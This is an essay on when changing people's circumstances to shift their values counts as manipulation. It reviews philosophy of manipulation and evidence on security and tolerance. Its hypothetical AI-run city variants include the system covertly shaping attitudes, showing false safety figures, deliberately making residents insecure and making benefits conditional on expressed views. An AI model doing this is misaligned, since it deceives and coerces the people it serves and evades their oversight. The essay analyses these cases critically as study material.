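# Legitimate influence and manipulation when AI changes people's circumstances rather than arguing with them

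## What does it mean to change people's values by changing their conditions?

Influence through conditions means changing what people think, want or value by changing the circumstances they live in. If a state insures workers against unemployment, they may become more generous toward strangers some years later. If a city houses rich and poor people in the same blocks, it may change how the tenants think about poverty. In both cases, attitudes change without anyone arguing for the new attitude or threatening people who keep the old one.

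This subject now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI). Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, has mostly treated human preferences as fixed targets for a system to infer and satisfy. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences change with age, circumstance and the use of technology itself, so a system that serves people for years also helps form their preferences. They regard this influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself. This leaves open which kinds of influence people should accept.

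### What counts as a condition

A person's conditions are their security, options and surroundings. Security is how likely they are to lose income, home, health or physical safety, and how well they could absorb the loss. Options are the things they can actually do and what they would have to give up to do each one. Surroundings include neighbours, buildings, institutions and everyday tools, including software. Conditions don't include the arguments and evidence that others present to them.

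Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list six ways in which technology changes moral beliefs and practices: it adds options, makes decisions easier or harder, enables new relationships, alters the burdens and expectations within relationships, shifts the balance of power in them, and changes how people perceive a situation. The first five are changes in people's conditions. The sixth can also come about through persuasion, since a new metaphor can reach people through a speech as easily as through a machine. Danaher and Sætra do not claim that their list is complete, and a reply, *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), adds that moral concepts mediate between a technology and its moral effects. For example, the moral implications of "brain death" developed as the concept and new medical technologies influenced each other. The moral implications of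 "local" could develop in a similar way in a city whose housing software sorts applicants by whether they are local.

Conditions and evidence are also harder to separate than the definition suggests. A street without burglaries is a condition, and it is evidence that the street is safe. Someone who makes the street safer gives its residents a reason to worry less, but doesn't present it to them as a reason. This differs from persuasion because the influencer changes people's lives and leaves them to draw conclusions from the change, or to change themselves without drawing any.

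### Persuasion, threats and feelings

Rational persuasion influences people by offering reasons or evidence for them to assess. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) give the example of an AI assistant that gets a user to exercise by explaining the benefits for the heart. They regard persuasion as generally unproblematic because it respects the person as a competent reasoner, but they allow that it can still do harm. They also make an exception for some choices, such as whether to become a parent, that change the chooser's values in ways the chooser cannot know beforehand. They cite the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, who argues that even a good argument about such a choice may intrude on a person's right to find out for themselves who they will become.

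Coercion is influence by threats strong enough to leave a person "no acceptable alternative", a phrase Gabriel and colleagues take from the philosopher Allen Wood. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver similarly hold that coercive incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The boundary is unclear under both tests because incentives range from trivial to irresistible, and Gabriel and colleagues leave open whether coercion begins at an exact point.

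Coercion already works through conditions in one respect, since a threat changes what will happen to the person who refuses. Joseph Raz used this feature to distinguish coercion from manipulation, which on his account leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". By that distinction, influence through conditions belongs with coercion, yet unemployment insurance changes people's conditions without threatening anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reason not to classify all influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion as manipulation, and therefore wrong. Doing so would imply that only rational persuasion is ever legitimate, which few people would accept.

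Someone can also influence people by acting directly on their feelings. A graphic warning about smoking may frighten a smoker without teaching them anything new. Looking at the picture causes the fear but doesn't change the smoker's risk of disease. A tenant whose landlord shortens the lease also becomes afraid, but that fear is a response to a danger the landlord has already created.

A Facebook experiment on 689,003 users falls somewhere between the two. Researchers altered which posts appeared in people's feeds, and the emotions those people expressed shifted. A feed is part of a user's surroundings, but the researchers used it to influence the user's mood. Kanwal and Tran cite the experiment to show that platforms already shape people at scale, though it measured expressed emotions rather than values.

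All these terms describe how an influence works. Gabriel and colleagues define them without implying that the influence is right or wrong, so calling an act coercive does not by itself show that it was wrong.

### Costs, beliefs, choices and values

Changing a person's conditions can change four things: the money, time and effort their options require; their beliefs about the world; the choices they make with the same values; and the values themselves. A person's values change when there is a change in what they care about or how much they care about it. Adopting a new belief or switching to a better means to the same end is not in itself a change in values. For example, a commuter who switches from driving to a new tram line still wants to get to work on time.

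A small model keeps the four apart. Suppose that a resident of a city backs admitting newcomers if

w × b > p × c

Here b is the benefit of admission to the newcomers, and w is the weight the resident gives to outsiders' benefit relative to their own. The resident's estimate of the chance that admission will harm them, perhaps through a lost job or higher rent, is p, and c is how bad that harm would be for them. The numbers below are illustrative, and b is 10 throughout. The resident starts out opposed, and any one of three changes is enough to win their support.

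| What changes | w | p | c | w × b | p × c | Resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40 | 5 | 8 | opposes |
| Perceived chance of harm falls | 0.5 | 0.05 | 40 | 5 | 2 | supports |
| Savings or insurance cut the cost of harm | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 4 | supports |
| Weight given to outsiders rises | 0.9 | 0.2 | 40 | 9 | 8 | supports |

Only the rise in w, the weight the resident gives to outsiders, is a change in values. A resident who now thinks harm is unlikely, or who now has insurance that would reduce the loss, chooses differently but cares about outsiders as much as before. If the other quantities stay at their starting levels, the resident switches once the probability of harm p drops below 0.125, the loss c drops below 25, or w rises above 0.8.

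An argument can also change the resident's mind without changing w. Suppose an advocate showed that the newcomers stood to gain 17 instead of 10. With w still at 0.5, the resident would count that gain as 8.5, which outweighs the 8 on the other side.

Outside the model, changes would rarely happen one at a time. Suppose w rises only to 0.6 and p falls only to 0.14. Neither change alone is enough for the resident to back admission (6 against 8 for the first, 5 against 5.6 for the second), but the two together are (6 against 5.6). The resident could then truthfully say that both their values and their beliefs had changed their mind.

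An opinion poll on admitting newcomers records only which side of the inequality is larger. To learn about w, a pollster would have to fix the other terms by asking, "If the chance of harm were one in five, and the harm this large, would you still let them in?" A resident with w = 0.5 would answer no, and one with w = 0.9 would answer yes. Waiting for hard times to see who changes back is a poorer test, because a resident who opposes newcomers again when insecurity returns may never have changed their values, or may have changed them twice.

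An AI system faces the pollster's difficulty too. Kanwal and Tran propose a model that tracks the state of the world, the person's beliefs about it and the person's preferences from one moment to the next. The AI's action and the way designers have set up the interaction both affect what all three are likely to be at the next moment. The system cannot observe the beliefs or preferences, so it has to infer them from behaviour, feedback and language. Roughly, c belongs to the world, p to the beliefs and w to the preferences.

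Kanwal and Tran use "preferences" as a broader term than "values". It covers passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to an identity and, most abstractly, values such as security or benevolence. Hunger, arousal and scarcity can shift what people want within hours. A resident whose flat is burgled may care less about outsiders for a month. In the arithmetic, this lowers w just as a lasting change would, but most people would not call it a change of values unless it lasted.

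Some economists would deny that w ever changes. George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed in 1977 that tastes are stable and much the same in everyone, and that apparent changes of taste come from changes in costs and information. They explained fashion, for instance, as a steady demand for social distinction, which last decade's clothes no longer supply. Likewise, someone with money in the bank suffers less from a given loss, so perhaps the newly secure resident was always willing to be generous when giving hurt this little. This would be a fall in c, and anyone who claims to have found value change should rule it out first. The proposal is weaker as a claim about every case, because a theorist who may add hidden goods and adjust their costs can fit almost any behaviour to constant tastes, which makes the constancy an assumption rather than a finding. Some causes also act directly on what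 a person values. Heroin alters the nervous system on which a person's preferences depend, and it would be surprising if it left every preference unchanged.

### A city and six variants

A hypothetical city hands its benefits, housing and job matching to an AI system. The system decides how quickly to pay each claim, which household gets which flat and who sees which vacancies. After some years, residents have become more accepting of newcomers, although nobody campaigned for that. The story has six versions, and in one of them (D) residents become less accepting instead.

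- Variant A: The system gives residents real security. Payments arrive on time, tenancies last, and people who lose a job soon find another. The city provides this openly and for its own sake.
- Variant B: The system provides the same real security, but in order to shift attitudes toward newcomers, and it does so without the residents' knowing of that aim.
- Variant C: The system creates a false impression of safety. Residents see reassuring figures on their screens while their actual chance of loss stays where it was.
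- Variant D: The system deliberately makes residents less secure, through late payments and short leases, in order to harden their attitudes.
- Variant E: The system makes benefits conditional on showing the wanted attitudes. Residents who speak warmly of newcomers keep their payments, and others lose them.
- Variant F: The system pursues some other target, such as filling vacancies faster, and the shift in attitudes is a side effect that nobody foresaw.

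If there is an aim to change attitudes, officials may have written it into the system's instructions, or the system may have acquired it in training. The variants do not specify which.

They also mostly leave open which quantity changed in the resident. In A, B and F, steadier incomes could lower p, cut c or raise w, and the results would look alike from outside. In C, p changes first. The resident believes the chance of harm is 0.05 when it is really 0.2, and would still oppose admission if they knew the true figure. D can undo existing support. A resident with w = 0.9 who backed newcomers by 9 against 8 would oppose them if p rose to 0.25, because the balance would then be 9 against 10.

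Variant E can produce a show of support without changing w, p or c. Suppose the resident would lose a benefit worth 4 units to them if they seemed hostile. Adding 4 to the left-hand side gives 9 against 8, so the resident expresses support. It is at least possible that years of doing this would raise w. Kanwal and Tran review psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their preferences had been weak or uncertain.

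Gabriel and colleagues list the influencer's intent, the opacity of the influence and the balance of power among the factors that affect whether an influence is permissible. Intent and opacity vary across the six variants. A and B, for instance, differ only in the aim and whether it is concealed. The balance of power hardly differs, because the same system controls the resident's home and income in every variant, including A.

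### Whether the influence was legitimate, and whose attitude it is

The variants raise the questions of whether the influence was legitimate and whether the resulting attitude is the resident's own. The first depends on the aims of whoever was responsible for the system, what they concealed and what power they used. The second depends on how the resident came by the attitude or on whether the resident stands by it now.

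Because the questions are about different parties, their answers can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. An honest way would have been better, and that counts against what he did, but the decision he protected was still hers. In another case there, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that opens new careers to her and makes her better at self-criticism. She may have a complaint against the teacher, but that would not show that the interests she developed in the class aren't her own.

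The same gap can exist in the city example. Residents in A and B may live in identical security and hold identical views for identical reasons, as far as they can tell. The only difference may be a memo at city hall that no resident ever reads. Even if that memo made B illegitimate, we would need a further argument to show that it made the residents' tolerance any less their own. Theories based on an attitude's history differ on whether other people's hidden intentions are part of that history.

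The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. In F, nobody set out to change anyone's attitudes, so there may be no one to blame for the change. A resident could still notice that their opinion of newcomers had risen and fallen for years with the reliability of their payments, and doubt whether the opinion was ever their own.

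## Do people's moral attitudes really follow their security and options?

In the example of the city, residents' acceptance of newcomers rises and falls with their own security. There is a plausible evolutionary reason to expect real people to behave this way, and surveys across many countries fit the pattern. The few experiments that have changed adults' actual circumstances give it much less support.

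Most of these studies record whether people like outsiders or support policies that help them, which doesn't show why their attitudes changed. In the earlier model (w × b > p × c), a resident's answer could change because they give more weight w to the newcomers' benefit b, or because the chance of harm p or its severity c has fallen.

### Concern for outsiders as a flexible trait

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people inherited a capacity for both exclusivist and inclusivist morality, and that the conditions in which they grow up affect which one develops. An exclusivist morality keeps moral concern largely within one's own group, while an inclusivist one extends it to foreigners, minorities or even animals. Buchanan and Powell disagree with the many writers on evolution who hold that people are "hard-wired" for the exclusivist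 kind.

Their model is the water flea. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water while developing. Armour slows the flea and uses energy, so a flea that grew it in safe water would be worse off. Biologists call such a trait adaptively plastic. The same inherited mechanism produces different results in different environments, in response to cues that reliably signalled danger in the past.

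For early humans, strangers could bring violence, disease and competition for scarce food, but a group that treated every stranger as an enemy would have lost trade, marriage partners and military allies. Buchanan and Powell infer that groups able to move between wariness and cooperation did better than groups capable only of wariness. They therefore expect exclusion to develop where signs of threat are strong and to weaken where those signs are absent. They suggest that inclusiveness may be more like a dial than a switch, since a morality can be more or less inclusive, and can be inclusive in only some respects.

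Buchanan and Powell's theory is mainly about development, but they also predict that societies that have become inclusive will become less so if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have returned. People learn about outsiders from what others tell them as well as from experience, so a false report of danger can have the same effect as a real danger. On this theory, the false reassurance in variant C of the city could work as well as the real security in variant A, for as long as residents believed it.

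In the model's terms, Buchanan and Powell claim that the dangers people perceive while growing up help to set w. But safe conditions can also produce friendly behaviour without changing w. A merchant can treat foreigners well because they are good customers, without caring about them any more than before. Buchanan and Powell accept that such self-interest probably governed most early dealings between groups. They also accept that favouring one's own group varies less with circumstances than hostility to other groups does. Hostility would be a negative w, where harm to outsiders counts as a gain. Security might raise w from below zero to, for example, 0.3, which would end the hostility but leave the resident in the earlier example well short of the 0.8 needed to support admission.

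Buchanan and Powell claim that security makes inclusion possible, not that it is enough to make people inclusive. Their main historical example is the British campaign against slavery. Britain in the late eighteenth century was richer and safer than it had ever been, but abolitionists still had to persuade people. They arranged speaking tours by freed slaves, distributed drawings of the conditions on slave ships and supplied the clergy with ready-made sermons. They also depended on printing and a literate public. Culture can also slow change. Buchanan and Powell cite research that traces the honour culture of the American South to herders who settled there from lawless regions, where a reputation for violence deterred thieves. That culture has been slow to change even though the conditions that produced it have largely gone. The theory therefore gives only limited support to the story of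 the city, where acceptance of newcomers rose although nobody campaigned for them.

### Evidence for the theory

Buchanan and Powell's evidence is mostly correlational. The evolutionary psychologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill found that ethnocentric, xenophobic and authoritarian attitudes are more common in cultures with more infectious disease. Racist behaviour tends to increase in severe economic downturns, and outbreaks such as Ebola have led people far from the disease to favour harsh treatment of immigrants. These findings fit the theory, but also a simpler explanation. Someone who avoids strangers during an epidemic may care about them as much as ever and think, rightly or wrongly, that p has gone up.

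Buchanan and Powell also describe chimpanzees and bonobos, which are equally close relatives of humans. Chimpanzees depend on scarce and scattered food, and their groups often raid and kill one another. Bonobos have abundant food, and their groups get along relatively peacefully. This contrast supports the idea that scarcity favours hostility. It doesn't show that individuals adjust to their surroundings (plasticity), because on Buchanan and Powell's account bonobos became peaceful through natural selection after the two species had separated.

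Experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues come closer to measuring how people treat strangers. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, who decides beforehand which offers to refuse. If the stranger refuses, neither player gets anything. People from societies with developed markets made much fairer offers than people from societies without them. Buchanan and Powell attribute the difference to norms that spread where strangers regularly trade.

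A fair offer in this game is still a poor measure of w. Suppose the sum is 100, and the proposer expects the other player to refuse an offer of 20 half the time but always accept 40. Offering 20 would earn the proposer 40 on average (half of 80), while offering 40 would earn 60, so a selfish proposer would offer 40. People in market societies may care more about fairness, or they may have learned that strangers refuse unfair offers. The comparison is also between whole societies, which differ in much more than their markets.

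### Security in childhood and change between generations

According to Kanwal and Tran's summary, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart also argued that conditions early in life shape people's core values, and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. He thought the most important condition was existential security, meaning that people can take their survival for granted. Those who grow up with it are freer to care about other things, and he expected them to be more tolerant of outsiders.

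If Inglehart is right, attitudes should follow security only after a long delay. If a city became secure today, the attitudes of its fifty-year-olds would change little. The city's average attitudes would shift over several decades, as children who grew up in security became adults and older residents died.

Kanwal and Tran report that large cross-national surveys find differences in values between generations, and that these are closely linked to economic security and stable institutions. But secure countries also tend to have more schooling, better courts and freer media, any of which might affect attitudes. Buchanan and Powell think that prosperity and inclusive morality help to cause each other. If so, the correlation between them overstates the effect of prosperity alone.

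In surveys, the effect of a person's generation is also hard to separate from the effects of growing older and of living through a particular period. The following invented figures for average acceptance of newcomers, on a 100-point scale, show the problem.

| Year of survey | People aged 30 | People aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 60 | 45 |
| 2030 | 75 | 60 |

The people who were 30 in 2000 scored 60 then and score 60 again in 2030, and two explanations fit these figures. Inglehart's is that they have kept the attitudes of their youth while a more accepting generation has grown up behind them. The other is that everyone loses half a point a year through ageing and gains half a point a year because life is becoming more secure, so the two changes cancel out for anyone who lives through both. Adults respond to their current security only under the second explanation.

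More surveys of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, because a person's age always equals the survey year minus their birth year. Researchers have to make an outside assumption, such as that ageing has no effect on tolerance, or find a case where security changed for some people but not for others of the same age.

### Imagining safety

Psychologists can change people's sense of safety in a few minutes. In *Superheroes for change*, Napier, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked some participants to imagine that a superpower had made them invulnerable to physical harm. Others imagined being able to fly, which is also pleasant to think about but less related to safety. Everyone then described their political views.

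Pacific Standard's *How Fear of a Physical Threat Can Foster Social Conservatism* describes two experiments in which some people imagined being invulnerable. In the first, with 145 people, Republicans who imagined this rated themselves as less socially conservative than Republicans who imagined flying, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans on this scale shrank by more than half. In the second, with 128 people, conservatives who imagined being invulnerable were less resistant to social change, but the exercise had no reliable effect on their acceptance of inequality. Liberals' views did not change in either experiment.

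Halving a partisan gap would be a very large effect if it lasted, but participants answered just after the exercise, and the researchers claimed an effect only for as long as the feeling of safety continued. The groups were also small. Even if half of the 145 people in the first experiment had been Republicans, only about 36 of them would have read each story. Groups this small give imprecise estimates, and a result found in only part of the sample needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

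The exercise also may not have changed anyone's values. A participant who imagines that nothing can hurt them is imagining that c is zero, at least for physical harm. They may then describe the views they would hold in that situation with the same w. The experimenters asked about political identity and social change, and neither question measures how much someone cares about outsiders.

Related research on threat has not held up well. Oxley and colleagues reported that people whose bodies reacted more strongly to threatening images were also more conservative. *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats* describes a preregistered replication with the original images and 202 people in Philadelphia, more than four times as many as in the original study. It found no evidence of the correlation. This weakens the wider claim that fear explains much of the difference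 between conservatives and liberals, but it doesn't refute Napier and colleagues, who changed how safe people felt and did not measure their bodily reactions. Other researchers have had trouble replicating the results of experiments that remind people of their own death, or that tell them their ethnic group is becoming a smaller share of the population.

### Three years of cash

A study in Illinois and Texas tested the effect of a real and lasting change in circumstances. Non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month, a total difference of $34,200 per person. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups should have been otherwise alike.

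The researchers planned their methods beforehand in *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*. They would recruit people aged 21 to 40 with household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty line, excluding anyone who lived in public housing or received disability benefits, because the extra income could have made them lose that support. David Broockman and colleagues reported the political results in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024), and OpenResearch, the organisation behind the study, gives further details in *Key Findings*.

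| Attitude | Planned measure | Effect of the larger payments | What could cause a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and policy preferences | Agreement with statements on tax, welfare, abortion, immigration and other issues | Largely none | w, b, p or c |
| Trust in institutions | Ratings from 0 to 10 of politicians, Congress, the legal system and state government | None | Beliefs about institutions |
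| Warmth toward other racial groups | Rating from 0 to 100 | Up by about 2 points | Mood, liking or possibly w |
| Warmth toward one's own racial group | Rating from 0 to 100 | Up by about 2 points | Mood or liking |
| View of the state's governor | Rating from 0 to 100 | More favourable | Mood or credit for the money |
| Importance of work | Agreement with statements such as that work is a duty to society | Some evidence of an increase | Values other than w |

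The rise in warmth toward other racial groups is the result closest to the claim about security and inclusion, but it is small. Someone who would have rated another group at 60 would now rate it at about 62. People also became warmer toward their own group by about the same amount, so the gap between the two ratings hardly changed, whereas a decline in exclusion should have narrowed it. OpenResearch suggests that recipients were simply in a better mood and rated many things more highly, including governors who had nothing to do with the payments.

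Savings should also have reduced c, because they help people absorb the loss of a job or a rise in rent. In the earlier example, halving c was enough to win the resident's support, but real policy views barely moved. The payments may have reduced c by too little, few participants may have been close to changing sides, or people's views on immigration may have little to do with what they personally stand to lose. The researchers also planned to analyse the immigration question together with several others, so a small change on that question alone could have gone unnoticed.

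The study also shows how far a survey correlation can mislead. Richer Americans are on average more conservative about economic policy. If higher income caused this, the payments should have made recipients more conservative, but Broockman and colleagues could rule out an effect as large as the correlation implied. Much of the correlation must therefore come from something else, or from a process that takes longer than three years. The same may be true of the correlation between security and tolerance.

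These results leave much of the security hypothesis untested. Recipients knew that the payments would end, and the researchers noted in their plan that people may behave differently with a permanent guarantee. Recipients also lived far apart, among neighbours who received nothing, so the study could not show what happens when a whole community becomes more secure. The researchers estimated that studying entire communities would probably cost billions of dollars. In addition, $1,000 a month does little about crime, disease or competition for housing, which are closer to the threats Buchanan and Powell have in mind. The city in the example, by contrast, would change conditions for all its residents at once and with no end date.

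### Other changes in adults' circumstances

Other studies of real economic changes also find limited effects, some in an unexpected direction. Brunner, Ross and Washington, in *Economics and Ideology*, compared votes on California ballot measures with changes in labour demand that voters had not caused. When the local economy improved, support for redistribution fell. Votes on non-economic questions also shifted, but by less.

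A better economy therefore made voters less willing to support taxes that help the poor. They may have cared just as much about poor people, since someone who expects to earn more also expects to pay more for redistribution and receive less from it. Brunner and colleagues also found that turnout fell when the economy improved, so part of the change may have come from different people voting rather than from the same people changing their minds.

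Lottery winners are useful to researchers because a prize, unlike a salary, doesn't depend on a person's education or upbringing. In a study by Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green, winners changed their views on the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die, but their views on other economic issues stayed essentially the same. They seem to have changed their minds only about the policy that their new wealth made personally important.

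A Finnish experiment gave more support to the security hypothesis. The government replaced the ordinary benefits of 2,000 unemployed people with €560 a month for two years, with no conditions. Recipients reported less stress, more trust and more confidence in their future than people on ordinary benefits. However, the survey had a low response rate, and the government began requiring people on ordinary benefits to prove they were looking for work partway through the experiment. Some of the difference may therefore come from worse treatment of the comparison group. Trust is also mainly a belief about how other people will behave, which makes it closer to p than to w.

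The source of the money may matter too. OpenResearch points out that earlier studies found larger political effects from government payments, and suggests that people were responding to the government they thought was responsible rather than to the income itself. In the city, residents who start to receive their benefits on time may come to like city hall more without warming to newcomers.

### Slow change and effects on children

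Three years may be too short to see attitudes change. LSE's *Does income shape political attitudes* argues that income affects political views slowly, through small changes that add up over a lifetime. The usual methods compare the same person's answers before and after a change in income, and can easily miss such a slow effect. If greater security raised acceptance of newcomers by 0.3 points a year, for instance, the total would be 0.9 points after three years and 12 points after forty. The first would be hard to detect in a survey, but the second would be a substantial difference between two people. Over forty years, however, people whose incomes differ also come to differ in their jobs, friends and neighbourhoods, so it becomes harder to tell which of these differences changed their views.

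There is somewhat better evidence that age matters. In *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, Randall Akee and colleagues studied how unconditional payments to families affected the later voting of both parents and children. The payments had no effect on whether parents voted, whatever their initial income, but they made children from the poorer families more likely to vote as adults.

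Inglehart's account would predict this pattern, which also fits Buchanan and Powell's emphasis on development. But voting is not a moral attitude, and a child from a more secure home might do better at school and vote more as a result, without caring any more about strangers. The study makes it more plausible that early conditions have lasting effects, but it does not measure w, p or c.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

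For adults, the best estimate comes from the cash study, in which a large rise in income over three years made people about 2 points warmer, on a 100-point scale, toward other racial groups. It increased their warmth toward their own group just as much and left their political views largely unchanged. Larger effects appear in laboratory studies of a few dozen people per group, measured within minutes, and in comparisons between countries or generations that differ in many other ways. None of these studies isolates w, so even the real effects may be changes in mood or in beliefs about danger.

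Real gains in security may therefore do little to change adults' moral attitudes. In variant A, the city could make its adult residents much safer and barely change how they feel about newcomers. In variant B, it could do the same in secret and fail to get the shift it wanted. If acceptance did rise within a few years, a fall in p or c would be a more likely explanation than a rise in w. People can revise their view of a danger in weeks, but Inglehart, like Buchanan and Powell, expects deeper values to form largely in youth. Children who grew up under the system might change more, but the city would have to wait a decade or two to find out.

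The evidence on losing security is even weaker. The cash study and the lottery studies looked at people who gained money, and for ethical reasons no one is likely to run a three-year experiment that takes money away. The correlations with recessions and epidemics suggest, but don't establish, that fear can make attitudes harsher faster than safety makes them milder. Variant D, in which the city makes its residents insecure on purpose, could therefore have a larger effect than variant A, or a similarly small one.

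## Can rearranging someone's circumstances be manipulation?

Philosophers disagree about whether rearranging someone's circumstances can be manipulation. In variant B of the city, officials give residents real security with the secret aim of changing their attitudes. If Joseph Raz is right that manipulation leaves people's options alone and distorts how they decide, B isn't manipulation. Claudia Mills takes a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes changing the external, objective features of someone's choice from changing its internal, subjective ones. She prefers to reserve "manipulation" for some morally problematic cases of internal change, but accepts that other writers use the word more broadly.

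Those writers include the sociologists Donald Warwick and Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 distinguished "environmental" from "psychic" manipulation, and the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, who made a similar distinction. The political scientist William Riker wrote a book about environmental tactics. In a 2014 chapter, the philosopher Anne Barnhill described manipulation that changes a person's options or situation "and thereby changes her attitudes", which is close to variant B.

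### The man on the water tower

The usual example comes from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man called Smith asks to stay the night at a psychiatric clinic. He says he has fought with his wife and will end up drunk and brawling if the clinic turns him away. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later he is back with the police, who have "talked him down" and want the clinic to keep him for observation, and the officer admits him.

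Rudinow thinks that Smith plainly manipulated both the police and the officer, in different ways. The police falsely believe that Smith might have killed himself. The officer isn't fooled, because Smith told him the plan. The officer still thinks that admitting Smith is a misuse of the clinic, but the request from the police leaves him no workable way to refuse.

In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) uses the case to define psychological and situational manipulation. Psychological manipulation acts directly on the target's beliefs, emotions or desires, as Smith's performance did on the police. Situational manipulation arranges the target's circumstances to get the result the manipulator wants, as Smith did with the officer.

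In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, hesitated to call cornering someone like the officer "manipulation" and suggested "maneuvering" or perhaps "railroading" instead. He compared this cornering to herding cattle, which someone does from outside the animal, and manipulation proper to riding a horse. In 2021 he accepted that people use "manipulation" for both, but thought the two might turn out to be quite different.

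In variant B, officials change the residents' circumstances, as Smith changed the officer's. But the officer only did something he didn't want to do, and his opinion of Smith stayed the same. The residents, more like the police, sincerely come to think, and perhaps care, differently about newcomers. B therefore combines the means of situational manipulation with a result more typical of psychological manipulation, so an account built around either kind may fit it badly.

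### Tricks and traps

Noggle also divides situational manipulation into two kinds. In the first, the new situation changes the target's decision, as when legislators attach a "wrecking amendment" that makes a bill so unappealing that its own supporters vote it down. In the second, the target's decision stops mattering. For example, a party that gerrymanders, or redraws electoral districts to its own advantage, can win more seats even though every voter votes as before.

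A city that wanted to admit newcomers could insure residents against losses, giving those who opposed admission because of its cost a good reason to support it. Or it could redraw its wards so that opponents lost their council majority. Neither tactic requires anyone's values to change. But if security raises w, the weight a resident gives to outsiders' benefit, she supports admission because she cares more about outsiders, not because her options look different. Noggle's division doesn't cover this third case.

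Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for tactics of this general kind, which he described as "structuring the world so you can win". He did not think them wrong in themselves. In one of his cases, the chairman of an aviation club arranges a series of votes so that the club leases the planes he prefers. Different orders of voting would have produced different winners, so no order was neutral, and Riker saw no reason why the chairman should choose one that worked against him. Noggle finds this less convincing for electoral districts, because a map that disenfranchises a group of voters is worse than one that represents them in proportion to their numbers, even if there may be no uniquely correct map.

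Officials in the city could borrow Riker's defence, since they have to pay claims at some speed and offer leases of some length, and any choice may affect attitudes. But that doesn't entitle them to choose a speed or length for the sake of its effect on attitudes. Noggle suggests that gerrymandering may be objectionable because the party turns drawing boundaries, which was supposed to be an administrative task, into a source of political power. The same objection could apply to the officials, because paying claims and allocating flats are also administrative tasks.

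Noggle compares situational manipulation to a trap and psychological manipulation to a trick. A trap removes options, while a trick leaves them open and gets the target to pick the one the trickster wants. Traps usually need some trickery as well, because people avoid a trap they can see. Variant C is a trick because it gives false reassurance. Variant D is more like a trap, since it takes away reliable payments and long leases. Variant B is neither, because real security gives residents more options, and they have no false beliefs about how safe they are.

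The line between psychological and situational manipulation is also hard to draw. Suppose Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya unless she does what he wants. By Mills's test this is an external change, because Tonya can no longer both do as she likes and keep her friend. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife. Iago moves only an object, but the plan works through a false belief, so it counts as internal. Yet the threat seems at least as direct an attack on Tonya's mind as the handkerchief is on Othello's. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that philosophers still need to explain how the two kinds of manipulation differ and why the difference should matter morally. Two of the city's variants raise the same difficulty, since E works like Irving's threat and C like the handkerchief.

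Barnhill draws the line differently in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. She thinks we manipulate a person if we make them respond in a way that falls short of some ideal, whether we influence them directly or change the situation. A seller who bakes cookies before an open house does this, because the smell makes buyers keener on the house without making it a better one. We manipulate a situation if we change it so that the response we want becomes the ideal one. In her example, one parent doesn't want to go camping, and the other calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the reluctant parent now has a good reason to go, because the children would otherwise be disappointed. Barnhill admits that she has no single account of both kinds of manipulation and sets the camping trip aside. Her distinction is still more useful than Mills's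 for the city, because it lets us ask whether greater acceptance of newcomers is a fitting response to greater safety.

The philosopher Patricia Greenspan focuses more on what the target of influence can complain about than on how the influence works. She thinks people can reasonably resent having their choices set up to serve someone else's end, even an end they generally share, if they did not endorse it on this occasion. In one of her examples, a psychology class trains its professor to leave his favourite corner of the room by looking interested only when he stands elsewhere. He can still lecture from the corner, but the students have packaged his options so that he can't also have an attentive class. Greenspan holds that manipulation is unfair to the extent that the manipulator takes more than their share of power over another person's choices, whether by deception or otherwise. On this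 view, a resident who had always welcomed newcomers could still object to B. Greenspan is explaining what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong, and does not claim to define it.

### Accounts of manipulation and their counterexamples

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This definition fits subliminal messages and many online tactics, but much manipulation is obvious. Barnhill imagines a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to Brazil. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, though she may know exactly what he is doing. Other philosophers reply that the influence can be open as long as manipulators hide their intention, but the father's intention is obvious too. Noggle adds that people hide their intention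 to do almost anything objectionable, such as stealing cars, so concealment doesn't explain why gerrymandering is manipulative.

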